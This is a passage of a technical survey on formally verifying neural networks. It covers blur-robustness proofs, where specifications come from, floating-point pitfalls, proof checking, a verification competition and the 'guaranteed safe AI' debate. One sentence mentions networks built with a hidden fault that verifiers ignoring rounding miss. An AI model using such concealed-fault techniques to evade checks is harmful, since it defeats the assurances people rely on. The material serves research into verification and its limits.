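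Brückner and Lomuscio instead use a single number z to vary the kernel linearly from no blur (z = 0) to a chosen blur (z = 1). For a camera shaken diagonally over three pixels, each pixel has a weight of 1/3 at full blur. At z = 0.6, the centre pixel has a weight of 0.6 and its two diagonal neighbours have 0.2 each. Because the photograph is fixed, every pixel of the blurred picture is a linear function of z, so one extra layer can represent the blur exactly.

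Their verifier settled every query on a classifier with 11.7 million parameters, more than 120 times as many as the fire detector. For a 3-by-3 blur kernel that, at full strength, averages all nine pixels equally, it proved 32 of 50 images safe and found counterexamples for the other 18. However, these proofs may leave out some of the pictures that a real lens produces, because mixing a sharp picture with a blurred one doesn't give the same result as applying half as much blur. The veriFIRE encoding models the sensor more closely, and it blurs only the added fire because the recorded background has already passed through the optics.

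### Results for blur

The more realistic property was much harder to verify. Each query had a graphics processor and a limit of four hours.

| Result | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27% | 2.2 hours |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 11% | 44 seconds |
| Undecided after four hours | 1,251 | 62% | – |

The paper is inconsistent about the number of queries. Its description of the experiment mentions 1,698 backgrounds, chosen from the full set of 2,011, but the results section reports 2,011 queries, and the three counts add up to 2,011.

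The paper also gives an average solving time of 2,188 seconds (about 36 minutes) "over all queries". That figure is the total time for the 760 settled queries divided by all 2,011 queries, so it counts the undecided ones as taking no time. If each undecided query ran for its full four hours, the average was about 3.1 hours and the whole experiment used roughly 6,200 hours of processor time.

Many of the undecided cases may well be true, because counterexamples usually appeared within a minute, whereas the average proof needed more than half the time allowed. A longer time limit would probably produce proofs for some of them. But a quick search can miss a counterexample that depends on a rare combination of position, blur and intensity, and only a completed proof can rule one out.

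The 212 counterexamples mean that for at least 11 per cent of the backgrounds, some allowed fire goes undetected in the model. They do not give the probability of missing a fire, because the failures for one background may fill most of the allowed range or only a tiny part of it, such as the faintest fire at the strongest blur, exactly between four pixels.

### The imitation of the blur formula

The 548 proofs apply to the detector joined to the imitation network. The team compared the imitation network with the manufacturer's formula on training and held-out examples, found errors below the sensor's own noise level, and concluded that they are negligible. This is good evidence, because a usable detector has to tolerate noise of that size anyway, but it is not a proof, because the team checked only a sample of the possible inputs.

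Small errors in the patch can also add up. Suppose the imitation is wrong by 0.01 in each of the 25 pixels, and the detector's confidence changes by 0.2 for each unit of change in a pixel. If every error lowers the confidence, it falls by 25 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05. A proof that the confidence stays at least 0.03 above the threshold for the imitated patches would then not guarantee detection for the real ones.

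The team also plans to verify the imitation network. If they prove a limit on its error, the blur property could let each pixel of the patch vary by that amount. This would close the gap but add 25 inputs to a query that often times out with four. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* develops a method for a similar combination, in which a blur-like distortion and independent pixel noise affect the same image.

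A counterexample can be checked without the imitation. Anyone with the manufacturer's formula can compute the exact patch for the four numbers that the verifier returns, add it to the background and run the detector once. If the detector still misses the fire, the fault is real according to the formula.

### Using the failures to improve the detector

The developers examine the counterexamples to find which background textures or fire patterns cause them, then add similar examples to the training data and retrain the detector. After retraining, they need new proofs. They would also need backgrounds not used in the retraining, since a network can improve on the cases that exposed its faults without improving on others.

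Undecided queries lead to changes in the verification instead, such as different solver settings or narrower input ranges. Narrower ranges carry the same risk as discarding flawed runway pictures, because they may leave out cases the detector meets in flight. The team considers the results useful for finding weak spots, but says verifiers must handle larger networks before the method can become part of normal development.

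## Where specifications come from and what a proof can miss

The requirements for the wildfire detector came from customers and from a sensor manufacturer's formula. Other specifications come from engineers' rules, physical laws, existing controllers, labelled examples or the network itself. Any of these sources can produce a property that is provable but does not capture what people need. Even when the property is the right one, its guarantee can fail in use if the running network differs from the one in the proof, the verifier contains a bug, or the model of the environment is inaccurate.

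### Engineers' rules and physical laws

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for its accelerators and industrial plants. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe how recent safety standards recommend writing a formal property. A safety engineer defines a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, and a formal methods expert writes the limit as a formula for a verifier. These specialists use different terms and often misunderstand each other, so the process can take several rounds.

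One of their examples, that a temperature must never exceed 60 °C, is almost a formula already. Another, that the temperature should stabilise around 30 °C, requires somebody to decide how close counts as "around", how soon the temperature must get there, and in what weather. A formal methods expert who settles on 5 degrees and one hour has made an engineering decision. The formula can also miss the purpose of the rule. ACAS Xu property 2, for example, allows the needless turns it was meant to rule out.

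Physical laws leave less room for misunderstanding. In 2019, Chongli Qin and colleagues extended verification to non-linear specifications, including conservation of energy for a network that predicts how a physical system moves. For a one-kilogram weight on a light one-metre rod, the energy at height h and speed v is

9.8·h + v²/2,

and the square puts this property beyond verifiers that accept only linear conditions. Unless something pushes the weight, its energy cannot rise. But a network that always predicts no movement satisfies this law perfectly. At a height of 0.2 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, it predicts the same height and speed for the next moment, so the energy stays at 2.46 joules while the real weight has moved on. A physical law excludes some wrong answers and leaves many others.

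### An existing controller

If engineers already trust a controller, they can require a network to imitate it. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) does this for model predictive control, which plans ahead at every step by solving an optimisation problem. Some versions of model predictive control tolerate disturbances up to a stated size. The verifier computes the largest possible difference between the network's command and the original controller's. If that difference is within the tolerated disturbance, the network keeps the system stable.

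In the one-dimensional stability example, a command that is off by up to 0.05 has the same effect as the model error of that size, which the proof could allow for. The tolerance therefore comes from the task rather than a guess. However, a network trained to imitate another system inherits that system's faults, and some of the ACAS Xu tables violate the properties written for the networks that replaced them.

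CERN's cooling-tower network also approximates a predictive controller, but its published verification concerns other properties. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) checked selected properties that, according to Fink and colleagues, all concern the network's inputs and outputs. They give the example of whether the network can ever command a fan speed within a certain range. A verifier answers this by trying to prove that no input produces such a speed. A counterexample is an input that does, which shows that the network can use that part of the fan's range, but not that it does so at the right time or agrees with the original controller. The network was not yet in use when CERN presented the work in a set of slides, *BE ICS activities*.

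### Labelled examples

Robustness proofs take their specification from data, since each one covers a small region around a labelled example. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a handwritten-digit data set such regions can cover. In one example, a test image of a 1 differs from its closest training image by up to 0.53 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A robustness proof around the training image would need a radius of 0.53 to include the test image. No such proof exists, because the network mistakes an altered version of the training image for an 8 at a distance of only 0.2.

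This test image is typical. The largest radius for these digits in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit were much further apart than that. Proving robustness around every training image would therefore cover none of the test images.

### Rules mined from the network

Geng and colleagues propose describing a digit by which ReLUs in the network are active and which are inactive. They run all the training images of the digit through the network and record the active ReLUs. The rule for that digit then requires a ReLU to be active if it was active for at least a share δ of the images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1 − δ of them. With δ = 0.99, the rule includes a ReLU that was active for 995 of 1,000 images but leaves out one that was active for 600.

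For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, a verifier proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every possible image that fits the rule. The rule covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent. The digit 1 is the best case, although the abstract gives this figure for the whole data set. The rules for all ten digits together cover 78 per cent, and the paper reports a proof without a distance limit only for the digit 1. Raising δ to 1 extends the rule to 99 per cent of the ones, but the verifier then finds counterexamples. Lowering δ to 0.9 reduces the coverage to 11 per cent.

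These proofs show that the network is consistent with itself, not that its labels are correct. Suppose someone swapped the labels of all the ones and sevens before training. The network would learn to label a seven as 1, the mining step would find the ReLUs that sevens activate, and a verifier could prove the resulting rule just as easily. Ordinary mistakes can enter a rule the same way. If the network confuses a certain style of seven with a one, those sevens activate the same ReLUs as ones, and the proof guarantees that the network will mislabel them.

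Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that fits a verified rule for 1. Their table lists no such image for the digit-1 rule with δ = 0.99, so the picture may come from the other digit network they tested. Across all ten rules, the table lists 24 test images that fit the rule for a digit other than their label. The researchers attribute such cases to poor data, because some of these images look ambiguous to people too.

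*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that finds rules with decision trees, which make predictions through a series of tests, here on the values of individual neurons. The rules can predict either the network's answer or whether that answer is correct. A verifier can prove a rule about the answer but not one about its correctness, because no formula gives the true label of a new picture.

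One of the tool's rules for the digit 5 covered 78 per cent of the test images of that digit, and a verifier proved it in 15 seconds. But the proof covers only a box around the training images that fit the rule. When such a proof fails, the tool tries a smaller region and, as a last resort, a single training image, where the proof amounts to running the network once.

Mined rules can also reflect coincidences in the training data. Gopinath and colleagues applied the tool to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, using 263,168 neuron values for each of 497 pictures. A rule for recognising correct answers was right for every training picture it covered, but for only 67 per cent of the test pictures. Going by the reported percentages, CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test pictures correctly, which is also 67 per cent, so the rule did no better than assuming that every answer was correct.

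A mined rule can still help prove a property that comes from elsewhere. To show that every input in X gives an output in Y, a verifier can first prove that every input in X produces a pattern in a middle layer, and then prove that this pattern always leads to an output in Y. Each proof covers only part of the network. If the pattern is a poor choice, one of the two proofs fails, but the method never proves anything false.

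### Metres, degrees and scaled inputs

Engineers write requirements in metres, degrees and seconds, but most networks receive numbers that their designers have scaled to a common range, such as 0 to 1. If a designer scales speeds of 0 to 40 metres per second to that range, "faster than 30 metres per second" becomes "greater than 0.75". If the designer later retrains the network on speeds up to 50 metres per second and changes the scaling to match, 0.75 corresponds to 37.5 metres per second. A verifier that uses the old specification may still report a proof, but the proof no longer covers speeds between 30 and 37.5 metres per second.

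Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the quantities in a requirement and the numbers in a network. The gap affects categories as well as units. If a designer encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier that lets this input range from 0 to 1 also checks values such as 0.97, which are neither. A counterexample at such a value would be a false alarm. Listing the two valid values separately avoids the problem, but each input handled this way adds cases to the proof.

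The specification language Vehicle lets the user write a property in the original units and define the scaling in the specification. Its compiler then produces the scaled version for the verifier. In *Vehicle* (2022), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues also connect the verifier's result to Agda. Agda is an interactive theorem prover, in which people write a proof and the computer checks every step.

Their example is a car on a straight road that is 6 units wide, so its position must stay between −3 and 3. A crosswind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The Agda proof works by induction over the time steps and needs one fact about the network:

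|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

The ideal command is therefore y − 2x, and the network may miss it by up to 1.25. The reason for this limit becomes clear from the next position. Without a new command or a change in the wind, a car that moved from p to q would continue to 2q − p. The ideal command cancels this, apart from the sensor errors, and brings the car back to the middle. The next position is then

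e − 2e′ + r + w,

where e and e′ are the errors in the previous and current readings, r is the network's deviation from the ideal command, and w is the change in the wind. In the worst case these add up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, exactly the edge of the road. Because r must be strictly less than 1.25, the car stays on it.

Marabou, a verifier that can handle conditions relating inputs to outputs, proved the fact about the network. The network has more than 20,000 neurons, compared with 10 or 20 in earlier proofs of this kind in interactive theorem provers. Daggitt and colleagues admit that it is far larger than such an easy task requires. Vehicle stores the result with a fingerprint of the network file, so Agda can use the result without loading the network or repeating the verification, and Vehicle can detect when someone has replaced the file.

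### A gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried these tools on a controller for a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should glide down the line y = −x. Its six state variables are two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical positions. The network has 11 ReLUs and learned from 216 examples of a conventional controller's commands.

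The ideal specification was that from any starting state, the drone eventually comes within a small distance y* of the line and stays there forever. Kessler and colleagues could not express this in either of their chosen tools. Marabou, which they used through Vehicle, cannot handle differential equations, and CORA can follow the drone's motion only for a limited time. They therefore wrote five open-loop properties for Marabou and one closed-loop property for CORA.

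One open-loop property requires the network to pitch the drone down whenever it is at least y* above the line. A controller is better if this holds for a smaller y*. The smallest value was 46 after ordinary training and between 27 and 30 after three kinds of training designed to improve the result. The matching property for a drone below the line held only for thresholds of 42 or more, whatever the training. Horizontal positions in the training data range from about 0.5 to 42, so even a threshold of 27 is about two-thirds of that range. Kessler and colleagues consider these guarantees too weak to be useful.

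The properties cover every combination of speeds, angles and positions within the training ranges. Some of those combinations may never occur in a real glide, which may explain part of the difficulty.

Another property requires a drone just above the line to pitch up if it is moving fast and pitching down quickly. Every network satisfied it for every threshold, even though the training data contained no such behaviour. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), a larger network given ordinary training for the same task violated a version of this property on every random sample. The networks and the exact conditions differ, which may explain the contrast. It would also be worth checking whether any allowed input meets all the conditions in the version that passed, because if none does, every possible network satisfies the property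 vacuously.

The robustness property has a different weakness, which is that the test gets easier as the region shrinks. Kessler and colleagues wanted a Lipschitz limit, but Marabou could not include the input distance in the formula. They therefore allowed the output to change by up to L*/ε, where L* is a chosen constant and ε is the radius of the region. At the smallest radius, 0.00001, even the strictest test allowed a change of 1, although the controller's commands range only from 0.181 to 0.193. A success rate of 100 per cent at that radius is therefore no evidence of robustness. In a more demanding test, with a radius of 0.001 and an allowance of 0.01, 17 per cent of the training points passed after ordinary training and 24 per cent after adversarial training.

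In the closed-loop test, the drone had to be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. The adversarially trained network passed and the ordinary one failed. The starting set varied only the vertical position and fixed the other five numbers, because larger sets made CORA's computed ranges grow uncontrollably. The researchers also had to simplify the equations, split the starting set and use time steps of 0.01 seconds, and some runs still took more than eight hours.

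Input scaling also caused a problem. Robust training needs scaled inputs so that it treats them evenly. A change of 0.01 in every scaled input corresponds to about 0.4 units of horizontal distance but only half a degree of pitch. CORA supplies the network with physical quantities instead, so Kessler and colleagues added the scaling arithmetic to the network as extra layers.

Flinkow and colleagues trained their larger network directly on its properties, penalising every violation that a search found. With the drone far above the line, the network behaved as required on 98 per cent of deliberately difficult inputs, up from 34 per cent. For a limit on how sharply the command may change, the share rose from 0 to 94 per cent, but the typical error in imitating the conventional controller grew sixfold, to about 18 per cent of the command's range. These results come from searches, so they are not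 proof of how the network behaves on the remaining inputs. The training also represents input regions as boxes with a fixed range for each variable, which do not fit "above the line" because it relates the vertical position to the horizontal one.

### Specification as a programming-language problem

Kessler and colleagues needed three programming languages and several workarounds for one small drone. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that such difficulties call for better languages as well as faster verifiers. A property often has separate versions for training, for the verifier and for the proof about the whole system. Nothing ensures that these versions agree, and researchers have found mismatches even for simple robustness properties. Cordeiro and colleagues want people to write a specification once and have a compiler translate it for each use.

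They list several faults in the original version of VNN-LIB, the language that most verifiers read, besides its limit of one network at a time. It had no variables for whole images, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines of text. Users had to describe the violation instead of the requirement, which makes it easy to reverse a sign or a condition. The language also lacked a formal definition, as did ONNX, the file format for the networks. The ONNX documentation described convolution in a single sentence with no formula.

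VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes some of this. It has a formal grammar and strict types, according to Ladner and colleagues, and it can express the monotonicity, network-comparison and non-linear benchmarks of 2026. Parsers exist for four programming languages, so developers no longer have to write their own and risk interpreting the same file differently. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 competition's regular track came with a version in the new language, and four of the six in the extended track were available only in that language. A specification still describes the numbers that enter and leave the network, so someone has to convert metres and degrees into those numbers before writing it.

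The more ambitious proposal is a single language for training, specification and proof, with dependent types. These types can include facts about their values, such as the length of a list, and the compiler rejects programs that contradict those facts. Cordeiro and colleagues compare existing tools on five features, including a precise definition of what a specification means and the ability to produce checkable proofs. No tool had all five, and α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier, had none. This supports their complaint, but it also shows how far verification has come through better algorithms alone. A better language would prevent errors in translating a requirement, but Kessler and colleagues could not have used it to determine how close to the line their drone needs to stay.

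### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. With real numbers, both orders give 1.

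Floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes real arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard developed a search for inputs that violate a proved property when the network runs in floating point. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden fault that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. Conversely, a counterexample in real arithmetic may disappear when the actual network runs, as researchers have seen on some competition benchmarks.

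A safety margin protects a proof against small errors. If a verifier proves that one score always exceeds another by at least 0.001, and rounding can change the difference by at most 0.0001, the first score will still be higher after rounding. A reliable limit on the rounding error is hard to find because the error depends on the order of the calculations. An ONNX file does not fix that order, graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and some software chooses between several convolution algorithms while it runs.

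One remedy is to make the verifier account for rounding, as PyRAT's developers say their tool does on ordinary processors. Another is to run the network on whole numbers, which can be added in any order with the same result as long as they stay within range. This requires different verification methods. A third is to verify the program that will run. CERN's comparison included PLCverif, which checks the code of industrial controllers and can reveal errors made when engineers translate a network into that code. Fink and colleagues found that such general program checkers don't scale to large or deep networks.

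### Verifiers that show their work

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Reluplex apparently reported a false result on ACAS Xu. In the 2026 competition, a late bug in a new tool called Agate made it return invalid counterexamples. Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is valid, but when a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, there is no input to test.

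Proof production addresses this problem. The verifier records why no counterexample exists, and a much simpler program checks the record. The small network from the first section shows what such a record contains. The property was that f never exceeds 1.5, and the proof had two cases. In the case x1 ≥ x2, a counterexample would have to satisfy

x1 − x2 > 1.5, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.

The last two conditions imply that x1 − x2 is at most 1, which contradicts the remaining condition. For each case, the verifier only has to record which conditions to combine and with what weights. The checker adds the weighted conditions, confirms the contradiction, and confirms that the cases cover all inputs.

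Marabou can produce such proofs, with one contradiction at the end of each branch in its tree of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports that these proofs can take up a lot of memory because they have to cover every branch, and that the verifier has to switch off optimisations the proof format cannot describe. The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. A version written in Imandra, a language designed for formal proofs, uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly.

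Elboher and colleagues propose producing the proof for a smaller network whose outputs always include the original's. Suppose two neurons always have values between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and 2. Together they contribute between 1.2 and 1.5, so the smaller network can replace both neurons with that range. A complete proof then has to show that the smaller network satisfies the property and that its outputs do include the original's. Using the smaller network should make proofs shorter, but the paper reports no implementation or measurements.

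### What the competition checks

The verification competition cannot check every answer, because competing tools don't have to supply proofs. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, an incorrect answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns. If two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false claim that a property holds therefore earns full points as long as no other tool finds a counterexample.

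The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs that satisfied the specification only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another could "violate" it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the standard software. Only the output still has a small tolerance, under the rule for borderline cases mentioned for the cruise-control benchmark. The organisers describe this rule as a compromise because the reference output is also a floating-point calculation.

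These checks mattered particularly for Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, because an AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote much of it. The tool combines several established methods with a new branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. The organisers describe no special checks for it, so its answers went through the same process as every other tool's. The organisers ran the network on its counterexamples and accepted its claims that a property holds unless another tool refuted them. Its agreement with α,β-CROWN and PyRAT on the ACAS Xu instances is good evidence that it works there, although tools that rely on the same methods could share a mistake. A checkable proof would remove the need to trust the tool's code.

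### Proofs about a model of the world

Even a perfect verifier can prove only what follows from its model. Some researchers still want to base the safety of much more capable AI systems on such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. Closed-loop proofs for cars and aircraft already have this structure, with equations of motion, and sometimes an image generator, as the world model.

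Advocates accept that the guarantee depends on the model, but point out that the model need not predict exactly what will happen. The proof about the car on the windy road, for example, covers any wind that changes by at most 1 per step. Such an assumption can be inspected, and a device on the car could measure the wind and hand control to a simpler system when the wind changes faster than that. Testing also depends on assumptions, chiefly that future conditions will resemble the tests, and these often go unstated.

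Critics doubt that this approach extends far beyond simple machines. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that people will not obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only proofs about rough approximations of it. For example, whether a new molecule is poisonous depends on biology that nobody can model completely. A model broad enough to allow for every possible effect would be safe to rely on, but a verifier could prove almost nothing with it.

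The chance that the model is wrong can also be much larger than the risk calculated in the proof. Suppose a proof limits the risk of an accident to one in a million within the model, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something that would cause an accident. The proof then supports an overall limit of only about 1 per cent. Monitoring helps with quantities in the model, such as the wind, but not with those that nobody thought to include. The taxiing system's designers could not have monitored the effect of the aircraft's own shadow before somebody noticed it in a simulator.

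AI may make proofs much easier to produce, as Vibecheck suggests, and it could also help people write and criticise models, but they will still need evidence about the world. Engineers can measure a car's stopping distance on different roads and add a margin. They have no comparable way to measure how people will respond to an AI system's advice, so the world model is the hardest part of the framework to justify for such systems.
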